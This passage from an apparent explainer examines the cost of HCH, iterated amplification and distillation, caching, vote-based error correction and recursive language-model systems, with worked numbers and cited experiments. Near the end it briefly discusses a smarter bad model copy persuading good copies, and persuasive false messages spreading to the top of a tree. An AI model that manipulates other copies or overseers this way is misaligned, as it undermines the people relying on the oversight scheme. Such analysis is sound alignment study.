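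The refutation therefore doesn't reduce the work of solving a formula with 99 variables, but it is a reason to be cautious about arguments from tree size. For 27 years, researchers treated exponential time for 3-SAT as a plausible minimum and used it to derive minimum times for many other problems. As Fortnow points out, those conclusions could still be true, but they have lost their support. When someone says that a task needs an exponentially large HCH tree, the evidence is often just that nobody has thought of a better split.

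Some tasks may not have a faster algorithm. The new algorithm for 3-SAT doesn't extend to every problem in NP, the class of problems whose solutions are easy to check. The best known methods for the Traveling Salesman problem, which asks for the shortest round trip through n cities, still take about 2^n steps. Rewriting this problem as 3-SAT adds so many variables that the new algorithm no longer helps. Whether P equals NP remains open, and a proof that they differ would also show that P and PSPACE differ.

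### Who finds the good split?

Even if a question can be split well, the people in an HCH tree have to find the split, and unlike the defender in a debate, they start without understanding the question.

People usually come to understand a hard problem by repeatedly asking a question, learning from the answer that it was the wrong one, and asking a better one. Someone with an hour can do this only a limited number of times, however good the consultants are. One skeptic thinks this limit is the main reason to doubt that HCH would be superintelligent.

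The skeptic illustrates this with a simple model in which each answer increases a person's understanding by a fixed percentage. If a person in the tree asks 60 questions and gains 10 percent from each perfect answer, their understanding grows about 300-fold. Someone working alone for years might gain only 0.01 percent per question, a thousandth as much, but would catch up after about 57,000 questions. After 200,000, their understanding would have grown almost 500-million-fold.

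In this model, adding levels to the tree doesn't help. More levels can improve the consultants' answers, but the model already assumes those answers are perfect. The time available in one workspace limits the person. The percentages are invented and real progress is much less regular, so the model shows only how HCH could fail.

People in the tree could also ask which questions to ask. The skeptic doubts that this would solve the problem, because finding the right questions may be about as hard as answering the original one. The person asking would also have to put everything they have figured out so far into words, which takes time and loses information.

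The researcher who suggested a tree of 2^100 people replied that its reasoning wouldn't have to resemble one person's thinking. Even a billion people could try a huge number of ways to split the problem, and 10³⁰ could try far more, so nobody would need the insight to choose the right split in advance.

How deep the tree can go depends on how well people can narrow down the options. With a vocabulary of 1,000 words, there are 1,000¹⁰ = 10³⁰ sequences of ten words, so trying every ten-word subquestion once would use up nearly the entire tree. Trying only plausible splits is more realistic but still takes many people. If everyone tries ten splits with two subquestions each, the branching factor rises from 2 to 20, and 2^100 people are enough for a depth of only 23 instead of 99. A year of labor by 8 billion people would reach depth 10 instead of 44. People would also have to recognize which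 of the ten splits had worked.

A depth of 23 could still be plenty if each split makes the problem much easier. The skeptic accepts that literal HCH could search through splits by brute force, but excludes this because no trained model could imitate a search that large. The other researcher thinks about a hundred rounds of amplification and distillation might be enough to approximate it, or perhaps a hundred times as many if distillation is imperfect.

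## Can caching and distillation avoid building the whole tree?

A tree with 10³⁰ nodes can take fewer than 10³⁰ pieces of work. If the same question appears at many nodes, caching its answer means working it out only once. There is also no need to build the part of the tree below a question that a trained model can answer directly.

### When questions repeat

Caching means storing the answer to a subquestion and reusing it whenever the same subquestion comes up again.

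For example, suppose someone wants to know how many ancestors a person has 29 generations back, counting anyone who appears twice in the family tree twice. A worker can ask how many ancestors the mother has 28 generations back, ask the same about the father, and add the two numbers. If everyone does this all the way down, the tree has a depth of 29 and 2³⁰ − 1 nodes, or about 1.07 billion. But the answer is the same for every person, so the worker can ask "How many ancestors does a person have 28 generations back?" both times. There are then only 30 different questions, one per level. At 15 minutes each, caching cuts the labor from about 268 million hours to 7.5. (With enough workers, the full tree would also take 7.5 hours on the clock, so caching saves labor here but not time.)

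A simple cache helps only when workers ask an identical question again. If they ask about Anna's mother and father, and then about her four grandparents by name, no question repeats and the cache saves nothing. To make questions repeat, workers have to leave out every detail that doesn't affect the answer.

Counting the possible questions can show that a tree must repeat some of them. In a task from Christiano and colleagues, workers apply a fixed permutation (a reshuffling) many times by repeatedly halving the number of applications. For 2³⁰ applications to one of 64 elements, the tree has about 2.1 billion nodes. But each question names one of 64 elements and one of 31 numbers of applications (2³⁰, 2²⁹ and so on down to 1), so there are at most 64 × 31 = 1,984 different questions.

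In the task with the open digits, caching doesn't help when there is only one question. The tree for six open digits has 127 nodes, and each has a different combination of digits filled in. Caching helps only when people ask about several patterns in the same table. Each digit can be 0, 1 or open, so there are 3⁶ = 729 patterns. Working out all of them separately takes 7,463 nodes, and caching reduces this to 729.

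Questions in ordinary language rarely repeat word for word. One worker may ask whether creatine is safe and another whether it has side effects. A cache could treat these as the same question, but then some workers would get an answer to a slightly different question than they asked.

### Storing actions instead of answers

In 2018, Ought built Affable, a program for answering questions through a tree of subquestions. It could store people's actions as well as their answers. When the same kind of situation came up again, Affable repeated the stored action without asking anyone. It could also export its stored actions as readable code.

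Its developer, Derek Elkins, wanted to check that a limited amount of human work could automate any computation. The test used the lambda calculus, a minimal programming language in which everything is a function. The expression λx.x, for instance, is the function that returns its input unchanged. Elkins answered the question "What does this expression evaluate to?" step by step for two short expressions:

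- (λx.x)(λy.y) applies this function to a copy of itself.
- (λx.λy.x)(λw.w)(λz.z) gives two inputs to a function that returns the first one.

After that, Affable could evaluate every other expression by itself, including exponentiation and programs that never stop. Elkins confirmed this by reading the stored actions as code.

Two examples were probably enough because the procedure Elkins followed uses the same few kinds of steps however long the expression is. Deciding what to ask about a film review doesn't follow such a short list of rules.

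Affable also saved only human labor. The computer still had to carry out every step, so a non-terminating program still ran forever, and the computer would still have had to process every node in a billion-node tree.

### Why automating 90 percent of the actions isn't enough

Suppose that a model can take over most of the actions in a tree, but people still have to do the rest. Ought argued in 2018 that even automating 90 percent of them wouldn't make an exponentially large tree practical. The size of the tree is roughly proportional to b^d, and people still have to do a tenth of it:

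b^d / 10 = b^(d − log_b 10).

With a branching factor of 2, people do as much work as they would in an unautomated tree about 3.3 levels shallower (log₂ 10 ≈ 3.3).

| Share of actions automated | Levels gained, b = 2 | Levels gained, b = 10 | Left for people out of 2³⁰ actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 3.3 | 1 | 107 million |
| 99% | 6.6 | 2 | 10.7 million |
| 99.9% | 10.0 | 3 | 1.07 million |
| 99.9999% | 19.9 | 6 | about 1,070 |

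The last row might be good enough for a tree with 2³⁰ nodes, but for one with 2¹⁰⁰ nodes, people would still have to take more than 10²⁴ actions.

Automating whole subtrees saves much more work than automating individual nodes. A tree with ten-way splits and a depth of 9 has 1,111,111,111 nodes, and automating 90 percent of them individually leaves about 111 million for people. Suppose instead that at every split, a model answers nine of the ten subquestions outright, so nothing below them needs to be built. People then have one workspace per level, or 10 in total, and the model handles 81 calls. The model still does about nine-tenths of the work, but the tree has only 91 nodes.

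The oracles in Mosaic did this, but they had read the passage. A model at the first level would have to answer a question that otherwise takes a subtree of 111,111,111 nodes. Its training data can't be exponentially large either, or the problem moves from answering to training.

### One level per round

Iterated amplification and distillation is a proposal for training such a model one level at a time. With two subquestions per question, it works like this:

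1. Train a model to answer questions the way a person would without help. Call it M₀.
2. Amplify it. Give a person a question, let them ask M₀ two subquestions, and have them combine the answers.
3. Distill the result. After repeating step 2 with many questions, train a new model, M₁, to give the person's final answers directly, in a single call.
4. Go back to step 2 and use M₁ instead of M₀.

M₁ approximates a tree of three people, M₂ approximates a tree of seven, and so on. The tree roughly doubles every round, as it does with amplification alone, but the system people actually run is always one person and two model calls. In *An Overview of Technical AI Alignment with Rohin Shah (Part 2)*, a Future of Life Institute podcast episode, Shah, an alignment researcher, describes this as building up the depth of the tree that the model approximates.

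A distilled model is usually a little worse than the system it imitates. Shah illustrates this with made-up capability levels. Distilling a person at level 5 gives a fast model at level 4. Amplification raises that to 8, distillation lowers it to 7, and so on. The method makes progress as long as amplification adds more capability than distillation removes.

Christiano and colleagues point out that if ten copies together do only 10 percent better than one, their answers are still useful for training. With that gain, distillation can lose up to about 9 percent before progress stops. If it loses 5 percent, capability grows by about 4.5 percent each round and doubles after 16 rounds.

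### What the rounds cost

Suppose each round needs 10,000 training questions, a number invented to show how the work grows. Each question takes three answers, two from the model and one from the person, so a round takes 30,000 answers.

| Rounds | Nodes in the tree that the model approximates | Answers produced in all rounds |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 30,000 |
| 10 | 2,047 | 300,000 |
| 19 | 1,048,575 | 570,000 |
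| 30 | 2.1 billion | 900,000 |
| 99 | 1.3 × 10³⁰ | 2,970,000 |

For one question and a depth of up to 18, just building the tree would take fewer answers. From 19 levels on, training takes fewer, and the trained model can then answer other questions in one call each. (The table leaves out the computation for training the models on these answers.)

The last row explains the estimate of about a hundred rounds for a tree of 2¹⁰⁰ people. If imperfect distillation required a hundred times as many rounds, the 9,900 rounds would take 297 million answers, which is a lot but still far fewer than 10³⁰.

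But a third of these answers would come from people. At 15 minutes each, they would take almost 25 million hours of labor, so a second model would also have to learn to do the person's part.

The number of rounds still grows with depth. According to a comment on Christiano's post about HCH, every level needs its own training process, so training can never fully reach HCH without a depth limit. Distillation does little for a long chain of single steps. Suppose workers have to apply a permutation a million times. If each worker asks for one application and passes on the rest, the chain has a million levels and needs about as many rounds. If they split the applications in half, 20 rounds are enough. An inefficient split is fine if it makes the tree wide rather than deep.

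### The experiments of 2018

Christiano and colleagues tested the method on five tasks, with a hand-written program for each in place of the person. The table shows how each program splits its task and how often the researchers ran the program during training.

| Task | Decomposition | Runs of the program |
|---|---|---|
| Apply a permutation of 64 elements k times to one element | Apply it k/2 times, then k/2 more times | 7,000 |
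| Find the value of a variable that depends on other variables | Find the two values it depends on, then look up the result | 6,000 |
| Add up the table entries that match a pattern | Set the first open digit to 0 and to 1, then add the two sums | 10,000 |
| Find the distance between two points in a network | Find the first point on the route, then the distance from there | 24,000 |
| Find the label that belongs to a point's group | Find a point on the way to the labeled one, then ask for that point's label | 20,000 |

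Without training, the first task would need the full tree, which has 127 nodes for 64 applications. The hardest questions in training had k = 63, which takes 31 splits and 63 single applications, or 94 nodes in total.

The size of a variable's tree depends on how the variables are connected. Eight of the 64 variables have a fixed value, and each of the others depends on two randomly chosen earlier ones. A question takes only about 13 nodes on average across all variables. But if each non-fixed variable depended on the two directly before it, the tree for the last one would have about 1.2 trillion nodes. That tree would contain only 58 distinct questions, so caching would be enough to solve that case.

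The tree for the distance task has no fixed size, because its full decomposition is circular. To find the first point on the route, the program queries the model for that same point. It then gets a second candidate, either by querying the model again or by picking a random neighboring point, and keeps the candidate that seems closer to the destination. This would never end if it ran as an ordinary recursive procedure. It works in training because the model always returns some answer, even if a bad one at first, and comparing two candidates improves on it slightly. So the model can learn something useful without imitating a finite tree.

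There were no separate rounds. Four processes ran at the same time:

- The program answered questions with the model's help, and the researchers recorded how it split them and combined the answers.
- A second model learned to imitate the program.
- This imitator took the program's place and produced many more answers, again with the main model's help.
- The main model learned to give these answers directly.

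The main model's training target therefore kept improving as the model did. In the permutation task, the model first learned to apply the permutation two or three times, which the program can do without help, and later learned to apply it more times.

The model learned all five tasks, with at worst a modest slowdown compared with ordinary supervised learning, in which a model trains on correct answers. Producing one training answer took 3 to 10 calls to the two models. Since the main model trained on each answer about 10 times, producing the answers took about as much computation as training on them, which roughly doubled the total per question. This factor depends on how many subquestions the program asks at a single split, not on how many levels lie below it.

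A form of caching reduced the computation further. Most of the work in answering these questions is reading the table or network they refer to, so the model did this once and then answered many questions from the result. This made training about ten times as fast.

The largest reduction was in the number of examples that had to come from outside the system. Supervised learning needed tens of millions of correct answers, while amplification needed only 6,000 to 24,000 runs of the program per task, at least 400 times fewer. The imitator had to learn only how to split a question once and combine the answers, which is much easier than solving the task. Christiano and colleagues expect realistic tasks to need many more examples, but think the gap between the two methods will probably remain.

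### How far the results reach

The trees in these experiments were small. The tree for k = 63 had only six levels, and a computer could easily have run all 94 of its nodes. The experiments show that a model can handle a tree a few levels deep without anyone building it, but that is far from a hundred levels. OpenAI's 2018 announcement of the work, *Learning complex goals with iterated amplification*, also described the idea as in its "very early stages" and the tasks as toy problems.

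A program did all the splitting, so the results also don't show whether people can split real questions well, or whether a model could learn messier ways of splitting them.

The training questions also have to include the subquestions, and the subquestions of those, or the model never learns to answer them. This was easy to arrange here. If the researchers had picked k at random between 2 and 63, only about 3 percent of the questions would have been about two or three applications, which all the others build on, so they raised the share to 20 percent. It may be harder elsewhere. For questions about economic policy, for example, nobody has a complete list of the subquestions that might come up.

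### When there is nothing to learn

Distillation can replace a large subtree only if the answers follow a pattern that the model can learn. Suppose the task is to find a string of binary digits that passes some test, and the model can already do this quickly for 20 digits. For 21 digits, a worker can ask for a solution that starts with 0 and for one that starts with 1. Each subquestion leaves 20 digits to find, so if the model can answer both quickly, another round of distillation adds a digit with little computation.

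But the model may have become fast by learning a shortcut that doesn't work on the subquestions. One critic of the method gave the example of a model that can nearly always work out the first digit from another number in the question. Once the subquestion fixes the first digit, this shortcut is useless, and each half could again take 2²⁰ tries. The worker can't adapt the shortcut, because the model can't explain how it finds its answers.

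Someone replied that the model could learn to estimate how likely each half is to contain a solution, so that workers search the more promising half first. This would reduce the average work but not the worst case. AlphaZero, a program that taught itself chess and Go, uses a similar method. It searches a small part of the game tree, trains a network to predict the result, and uses the network to search deeper next time. Christiano and colleagues consider their method, amplification, closely related. The major difference they see is that the rules of a game determine who has won, while the only standard in amplification is how the person combines the answers.

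For some searches, no such estimate is possible. A cryptographic hash function scrambles its input so thoroughly that solutions for short strings give no hint about longer ones. Every additional digit then doubles the work, with or without distillation. (Proponents don't count this against the method, since other ways of training a model would fail too.)

The intermediate steps in the tree may also be harder to learn than the task itself. In 2018, a model could learn translation from examples, but it couldn't learn to reconstruct translation from the rules of linguistics, which a tree of very small steps might require. Amplification would then get stuck at an intermediate skill, even though ordinary training could have reached the final one. Proponents accepted this as a general limitation.

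### Can any machine match the ideal tree?

Hubinger's proof for weak HCH uses a chain of people who each carry out one step of a computer, possibly 10³³ steps in all. A person can split the work by asking for the computer's state after half of the steps, and then for its state after the other half. If each round of amplification and distillation doubles the number of steps a model can handle, 110 rounds are in principle enough for 2¹¹⁰ steps, or about 1.3 × 10³³. The final model would then have to give the result of all these steps in a single call. For some problems, there may be no fast way to find that result, in which case no amount of training can produce such a model.

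For this reason, a commenter on *Alignment proposals and complexity classes* objected that safety arguments about ideal HCH don't apply to any system people can build.

One reply was that the objection wrongly assumes that no machine can solve problems outside P. Ordinary computers can run algorithms for these problems, but the running time grows so quickly that large inputs become impractical. A real system could therefore match the ideal tree on small inputs but fall behind it on larger ones.

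Other participants explained that the proofs limit the human to polynomial time but treat each answer from the model as if it arrived immediately, however long the model would need to compute it. The proofs show which answers a person could trust if the model were perfect, but they were never meant to show that the model would be fast.

Another reply was that most of the argument is right but not necessarily bad news for the proposals. The argument means that safety guarantees must also hold for imperfectly trained models. This is a substantial demand, since the appeal of the ideal tree is that people can reason about it without knowing how training turned out.

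The argument also matters less if the questions people care about have fast solutions that nobody has found yet. One commenter gave the example of estimating how efficient a wind turbine design is. If humans have no good algorithm for this, a general AI might write one and run it. In that case, the problem would never have been exponentially hard, and people just hadn't programmed a solution. A model could likewise learn to give the same answers as a huge tree with far less computation.

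Distillation can't replace every exponentially large tree, because some problems in EXP are provably outside P. For a particular open-ended question, it can replace the tree only if a shortcut exists and training finds it.

### Questions without a known answer

Christiano and colleagues left tests on complex real-world tasks to future work. They sketched a tree for one open-ended question, which of two designs for a public transit system is better, but didn't train a model on it. The first level compares how useful the designs are, what they cost and what could go wrong. Lower levels include questions such as what interest rate the city would pay to borrow the money.

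OpenAI's 2021 book summarization task was closer to open-ended, and people judged the summaries. But the trees had only about three levels above the leaves, and the model still had to work through the whole tree because an average book didn't fit in its context window.

Neither project tested dozens of rounds on open-ended questions. Such a test would have to show that the model keeps improving, say between round 10 and round 20, on questions where nobody has a list of correct answers. This is harder to check than in the 2018 experiments, where the researchers could compute the right answer. Distillation makes it harder still, because the model learns only the tree's final answers, and Christiano and colleagues expect that it will generally reach them in a different way from the tree. People can have the model split a question again and read the subquestions and their answers, but those answers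 come from the same model, with no tree of readable steps beneath them.

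## How many more calls are needed to keep errors from spreading?

The counts so far assume that one call per node is enough. But people and models make mistakes, and a wrong answer near the bottom of a tree can make every answer above it wrong. The usual remedy is to do the same work several times, which takes more calls.

Suppose each node is wrong with probability e, independently of the others, and the final answer is right only if all N nodes are right. The chance of success is then

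(1 − e)^N.

With an error rate of 1 percent per node, a tree of 10 nodes succeeds about 90 percent of the time. A tree of 224 nodes, the size used for an average book in 2021, succeeds 10.5 percent of the time, and a tree of 10,000 nodes practically never succeeds (about 2 times in 10⁴⁴). To succeed 90 percent of the time, the 10,000-node tree would need an error rate of about 1 in 95,000 per node.

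Many tasks are less sensitive to errors than this. A book summary can still be good if one leaf loses a detail, although whole-book summaries got lower ratings than the individual tasks. The formula can also be too optimistic, because it assumes that nodes in a deep tree are no harder than nodes in a shallow one.

An early test by the research group EleutherAI shows this. GPT-3, a model from 2020, had to evaluate nested arithmetic expressions, either directly or by writing out the steps in one response. In a second task, each function called the previous one twice, so the work branched. The table shows the percentage of correct answers.

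| Nesting depth | Expression, step by step | Expression, directly | Branching functions, split up | Branching functions, directly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 66.4 | 15.4 | 22.0 | 2.8 |
| 2 | 39.5 | 4.4 | 5.7 | 0.6 |
| 3 | 17.2 | 1.6 | 0.9 | 0.0 |

Splitting helped at every depth. But if each extra level had just multiplied the accuracy by another 66 percent, step-by-step accuracy would have been 44 percent at depth 2 and 29 percent at depth 3. It fell faster, and the share of incorrect steps rose from 34 to 80 percent, which EleutherAI took as a sign that the single steps had become too complex. (The published example prompt for the branching task also contains some wrong intermediate values, which may have confused the model.)

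Newer models still make errors on long tasks, but these often look random. In *A model of errors in transformers* (2026), models had to list the first moves of a ten-disk Towers of Hanoi puzzle with shuffled disk labels. The drop in accuracy on longer lists fit an accumulation of small random errors better than a breakdown in reasoning. This favors splitting, because repetition can remove random errors.

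### Voting on every node

Ought adopted the same remedy in its evaluation experiments with people. Even skilled participants sometimes misread a question or a text, so Ought began giving the same subtask to several people and deciding the answer by vote.

A majority of three votes is wrong only if at least two of them are wrong, which happens about 0.03 percent of the time when each vote has a 1 percent error rate. The table shows how often a whole tree succeeds with more votes.

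| Votes per node | Error rate per node | 224 nodes | 10,000 nodes | 1 million nodes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 10.5% | almost never | almost never |
| 3 | 0.03% | 93.5% | 5% | almost never |
| 5 | 0.001% | 99.8% | 91% | 0.005% |
| 7 | 0.00003% | over 99.9% | 99.7% | 71% |
| 9 | 0.000001% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% | 98.8% |

Two more votes divide the error rate by about 30, so a few more votes are enough for a much larger tree. In general, if each vote is right more than half the time, the error rate after k votes is at most c^k for some number c below 1. (For e = 1 percent, c is about 0.2.) The chance that any of N nodes is wrong is then at most N · c^k. To keep it below a target δ, we need

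k ≥ ln(N/δ) / ln(1/c).

The number of votes per node therefore needs to grow only as log N, so the total number of calls grows as N log N.

### Settling a node once or rerunning its subtree

This calculation assumes that a node's answer is final after the vote, and that every vote on the parent uses that answer. A full binary tree of depth six has 127 nodes, so three votes per node take 381 calls.

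The cost is very different if every vote reruns the whole subtree below it. The top question then takes three votes, each of its two subquestions takes three votes for each of those, and so on. Every leaf runs 3⁷ = 2,187 times, since there are seven levels of nodes, and the total is

3 · (1 + 6 + 6² + … + 6⁶) = 167,961 calls.

The effective branching factor has risen from 2 to 6. A tree with a branching factor of 5 has 19,531 nodes. Settling each node once takes 58,593 calls, while rerunning subtrees takes about 36.6 million.

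Running the whole binary tree three times and voting only at the top also takes 381 calls, but it doesn't improve accuracy. At an error rate of 1 percent, one run is right about 28 percent of the time, and at least two of the three are right only 19 percent of the time. Voting at every node takes the same number of calls and is right 96 percent of the time, because it removes errors before they can spread.

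Voting in stages also loses information. *Selective Verification in Multi-Agent Orchestration with Large Language Models* (2026) compares nine workers who report to one supervisor with three groups of three that each pass on only their majority verdict. If each worker errs 10 percent of the time, the single vote is wrong 0.09 percent of the time and the two-stage vote 0.23 percent, since four wrong votes are enough to decide the two-stage result if they fall two each in two groups. Passing on the vote counts instead of the verdicts avoids this.

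A node can be settled once only if all voters use the same subquestions. Two people may split the same question differently, and each split then needs its own subtree. Voting on the split first avoids this. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* reports a small multiplication experiment in which agents proposed several ways to split a problem in two and other agents voted for one. The system solved the two halves once each, then generated several combined answers and held another vote. If a candidate needs three votes to win, the system generates five candidates for each vote, so splitting a problem and combining its answers takes at least 16 calls, and each leaf takes at least 8. A full binary tree of depth five would take at least 752 calls, compared with 94 if the system generated every split and answer only once. With enough votes, the system solved every five-digit multiplication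 in the test and 95 percent of the six-digit ones.

### A million steps without an error

The same researchers' main experiment was a Towers of Hanoi puzzle with 20 disks, which takes 1,048,575 moves. Each call gave GPT-4.1 mini the general strategy, the previous move and the current position, and asked for one move and the new position. For each move, the system kept calling the model until one answer had three more votes than any other, and it solved the puzzle without a mistake.

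If an answer needs a lead of k votes to win and all wrong votes go to one rival, the chance that the right answer wins is

1 / (1 + (e/(1 − e))^k).

The model's error rate was on the order of 1 in 1,000 moves, so without voting it would have made about a thousand mistakes over the whole run. Requiring a lead of three votes cuts the error rate to about one in a billion moves, which leaves roughly a 0.1 percent chance of any mistake in the run. Each additional vote in the required lead multiplies the number of moves the system can handle by about a thousand.

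If c is the cost of one call and s the number of steps, the expected total is about

c · s · k / (1 − 2e),

and since k grows with ln s, the cost grows as s ln s. At least three votes per move come to more than 3.1 million calls. *Ingest*, a set of notes on the paper, puts the cost at about $3,500, which is roughly a tenth of a cent per call.

The scaling law also implies that using very small pieces takes less work. If each call makes m moves, two votes match only if all m moves match, and the total work rises by a factor of about 1/(1 − e)^(m−1). With an error rate of 1 percent, giving each call 100 moves takes nearly three times as much work as giving it one, and giving it 1,000 takes more than 10,000 times as much.

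If errors are random and independent, even enormous trees would need few votes per node. With an error rate of 1 percent, a lead of 4 votes gives a tree of a million nodes about a 99 percent chance of success. The HCH tree with 2¹⁰⁰ people would need a lead of only 16. Such a tree is difficult to run because it has so many nodes, and voting adds little to that difficulty.

The errors in the experiment weren't quite independent. Most moves took three votes, but move 10,241 took 18. Some calls misread which end of a list was the top of a stack, so they moved disk 13 instead of disk 2. Those calls also disagreed about where disk 13 ended up in the list. Only identical answers counted together, so their votes were split between two wrong answers.

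To reduce shared errors, the system discarded answers that were too long or badly formatted. Answers longer than about 700 tokens were wrong around 10 percent of the time, probably because the model's reasoning had gone wrong early on. Discarding them barely changed the average error rate, but it reduced the number of moves where the first two votes were both wrong.

### When the votes share a mistake

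Voting requires the right answer to be more likely than any single wrong answer, but not more likely than all the wrong answers combined. *From Discovery to Decision* (2026) gives an example in which each call is right 30 percent of the time, gives no answer 10 percent of the time and is wrong the other 60 percent. With 16 calls, the most common answer is right only 7.4 percent of the time if all the wrong calls agree, but 88.7 percent of the time if they are spread evenly over 32 different wrong answers.

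More votes also can't correct mistakes that every copy of the model shares. Suppose the wording of one question in a thousand misleads every copy. Then the error rate per node stays at 0.1 percent or more even with a million votes, and a tree of 10,000 nodes succeeds at most about once in 22,000 attempts.

Current models can repeat their mistakes very consistently. *AI Alignment for Digital Democracy* (2026) had models predict each voter's vote five times. Claude gave the same answer all five times for more than 99 percent of voters, and Llama for 84 to 90 percent. Using five runs instead of one did not significantly change the errors for the worst-represented group.

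Pushkin and Abbé's paper *LEAD* shows the most direct limit on the million-step method. It applied step-by-step voting to Checkers Jumping, a puzzle that takes fewer than 200 moves at the sizes in the table. OpenAI's reasoning model o4-mini failed, although a weaker model had made a million moves in Hanoi. The table shows the percentage of complete solutions.

| Pieces a side | Moves | One call per move | Voting until one answer leads by three | Voting with lookahead |
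|---|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | 143 | 14 | 76 | 100 |
| 12 | 168 | 0 | 16 | 56 |
| 13 | 195 | 0 | 0 | 76 |

The model made almost no errors on most moves, but on a few it was wrong more than half the time. It typically left out one checker when copying a long row of identical ones. More votes make this wrong answer more likely to win. Because each call receives only the current position, no later call can detect that a checker is missing.

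The last column shows Pushkin and Abbé's remedy. If the first votes on a move disagree, the model predicts eight moves at a time, starting from the current position and from the one before, and each prediction counts as a vote on the disputed move. This helps because a move that is hard to predict in isolation can be easy as part of a sequence. GPT-5.2 got its hardest move right half the time when it started at that move, but every time when it started two moves earlier.

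Voting and lookahead take many more tokens. With 13 pieces a side, o4-mini used about 0.46 million tokens per solution without voting, 1.5 million with voting and 7 million with lookahead. With 17 pieces, GPT-5.2's first votes were often unanimous and wrong, so Pushkin and Abbé raised the number of votes to 70 per move. The model then solved 80 percent of the puzzles but used 43.5 million tokens for each, 21 times as many as with ordinary voting.

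Using several different models may be cheaper, because they mostly struggled with different moves. But Pushkin and Abbé didn't test this.

### Errors in repeated amplification

Amplification has the same problem in every round. If answering a question takes ten answers from copies of the model, and each copy is wrong 1 percent of the time, the final answer is wrong almost 10 percent of the time. Distillation then copies these errors into the next model, and after a few rounds the model would almost always be wrong.

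Reliability amplification, a proposal from 2016, adds a step between rounds to lower the error rate. Three copies discuss a question, each proposes an answer, and all three vote for every proposal they approve of. The system picks at random among the proposals with the most approval. At an error rate of 1 percent, two or more copies are bad only about 0.03 percent of the time, but exactly one is bad 2.9 percent of the time. If the good copies can't recognize the bad proposal, it wins a third of those votes and the total error rate stays at about 1 percent. If it wins only one in thirty, the total falls to about 0.13 percent.

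Whether voting is enough depends on the model's initial error rate. In the best case, two good copies always outvote a bad one. If each round of amplification combines ten answers, a model with an error rate of 0.1 percent goes to 1 percent after amplification and to 0.03 percent after the vote, so it becomes more reliable. A model that starts at 1 percent goes to 9.6 percent and then to 2.6 percent, and it gets worse each round. The model improves only if its initial error rate is below about a third of a percent.

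With distillation, three votes triple the number of answers in each round, but the tripling doesn't compound from level to level because the next round starts from a single model again. The copies do have less time for the work itself, since they also have to discuss and criticize each other's answers.

Open-ended questions are harder than Hanoi moves because they can have many good answers. Suppose there are 99 good answers and one bad one, and every copy picks at random. If copies with good answers can't tell that the other good answers are also good, voting can't reduce the error rate below 1 percent. Long plans are also difficult because, even if three copies each have a sensible plan, the two that lose the vote have to understand the winning plan well enough to continue it if its author later fails.

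The proposal also assumes that the copies are about equally capable. A much smarter bad copy could persuade two good ones, or sway the choice between their proposals. Like any vote, the method also makes errors more likely on questions that the model usually gets wrong. The proposal treats making such questions harder to find as a separate problem.

### Persuasive wrong answers

Voting calculations treat wrong answers as random noise. *On the Reliability of Networks of AI Agents* (2026) fits the million-step result into a general theory of how networks remove errors, but excludes debate between models from the theory's basic version because messages in a debate can be wrong yet confident and persuasive.

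One critic of HCH thinks that persuasive messages unrelated to the question would dominate a very large tree. A worker far down the tree ignores the question and replies that the person at the top urgently needs to know something, and argues for it. If the argument is convincing enough, the next worker passes the message on, whether or not it is true. An exponentially large tree produces many such messages, and workers at each level choose which to pass on. The message that reaches the top may therefore be the most persuasive of an astronomical number. This can happen even if every worker is honest, because they pass on what they find convincing.

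The argument depends on how likely workers are to pass such a message on. In a simple model, a share g of the workers produce one, and each worker above passes it on with probability r. There are b^j workers at depth j, so the expected number of their messages that reach the top is g · (br)^j. This number shrinks with depth if r is below 1/b and grows exponentially if r is above 1/b.

If each worker asks ten subquestions and there is one such message per million workers, the problem is negligible at any depth when a message has a 5 percent chance of being passed on at each level. If the chance is 20 percent, about one message from depth 20 reaches the top, and about a thousand from depth 30. Voting doesn't necessarily lower r, because copies of the same person tend to find the same arguments convincing.

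One reply is that workers in HCH all want the same thing. Economists usually blame the inefficiency of large organizations on conflicts of interest, so most of the inefficiency might disappear without those conflicts. The critic answered that startups of about 20 people who trust each other still have plenty of coordination problems. Even honest people tend to play down evidence against their own answers, which makes those answers more likely to spread.

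Others suggested using the tree's size to limit errors by devoting most of its labor to checking and training. No company could devote 99 percent of its labor to this, but a tree of copies might. If the remaining 1 percent is enough for the task, this multiplies the labor by 100, the same as adding between six and seven levels to a binary tree. The critic objected that designing these checks is about as hard as aligning AI.

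Experiments could help more, because a false claim would have to pass tests as well as convince readers. The critic said the idea would look much more promising if workers could test many of the subquestions against reality. The critic also expected copies of a careful person to watch out for such messages, but didn't trust this intuition much, since most people probably think the same about themselves.

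Another researcher accepted that this kind of selection could become a major problem, but saw no strong evidence from real organizations that it alone makes teams useless. Such evidence can't show whether it would make a tree of 2¹⁰⁰ copies useless, because no organization has been close to that size or had identical members.

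## How fast do calls and costs grow in current recursive language model systems?

In a summarization tree, a program splits the text by a fixed rule, so the number of calls can be calculated in advance. In other systems, the model decides whether to split a task, into how many pieces, and whether to split those pieces again. The number of calls then differs from run to run and has to be measured afterwards.

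### A model that calls itself from code

Zhang, Kraska and Khattab (2025), in *Recursive Language Models*, let a model work on a long text without putting the text into its context window:

1. The system stores the text as a variable in a programming environment. It tells the model how long the text is and shows it only a short piece of the beginning.
2. The model writes code that searches the text, cuts it up or calls a model on any part of it, in a loop if necessary.
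3. The system runs the code and shows the model a shortened version of the output, and the model writes more code.
4. The run ends when the model marks an answer as final.

The researchers also set a depth limit. At a limit of 0, the model can write code but can't call other models. At 1, it can make ordinary calls. At 2 or 3, the models it calls can have their own programming environments and make further calls. Any call that would exceed the limit becomes an ordinary call.

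These rules do little to limit the size of the tree. The context window limits the number of rounds at one node. For example, GPT-5's window of 272,000 tokens has room for 136 rounds if each adds 2,000 tokens. But the code from a single round can start thousands of calls. *Recursive Agent Harnesses* (2026) describes a similar system with a default limit of three levels. If every agent above the bottom level started 100 others, the root and the three levels below it would have 1,010,101 agents in total.

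In the main experiment, GPT-5 worked at the top and the cheaper GPT-5-mini handled the calls. There were four kinds of task:

- **Code:** multiple-choice questions about software projects of up to 4.2 million tokens.
- **Documents:** questions whose answers are spread over several of 1,000 documents, 6 to 11 million tokens in all.
- **Lines:** questions that require classifying nearly every line of a list of 131,000 tokens.
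- **Pairs:** requests for all pairs of users in a shorter list (32,000 tokens) that meet some condition.

The table shows the score out of 100 and the average cost per question.

| Depth limit | Code | Documents | Lines | Pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single call | 24.0, $0.13 | too long | 44.0, $0.14 | 0.1, $0.16 |
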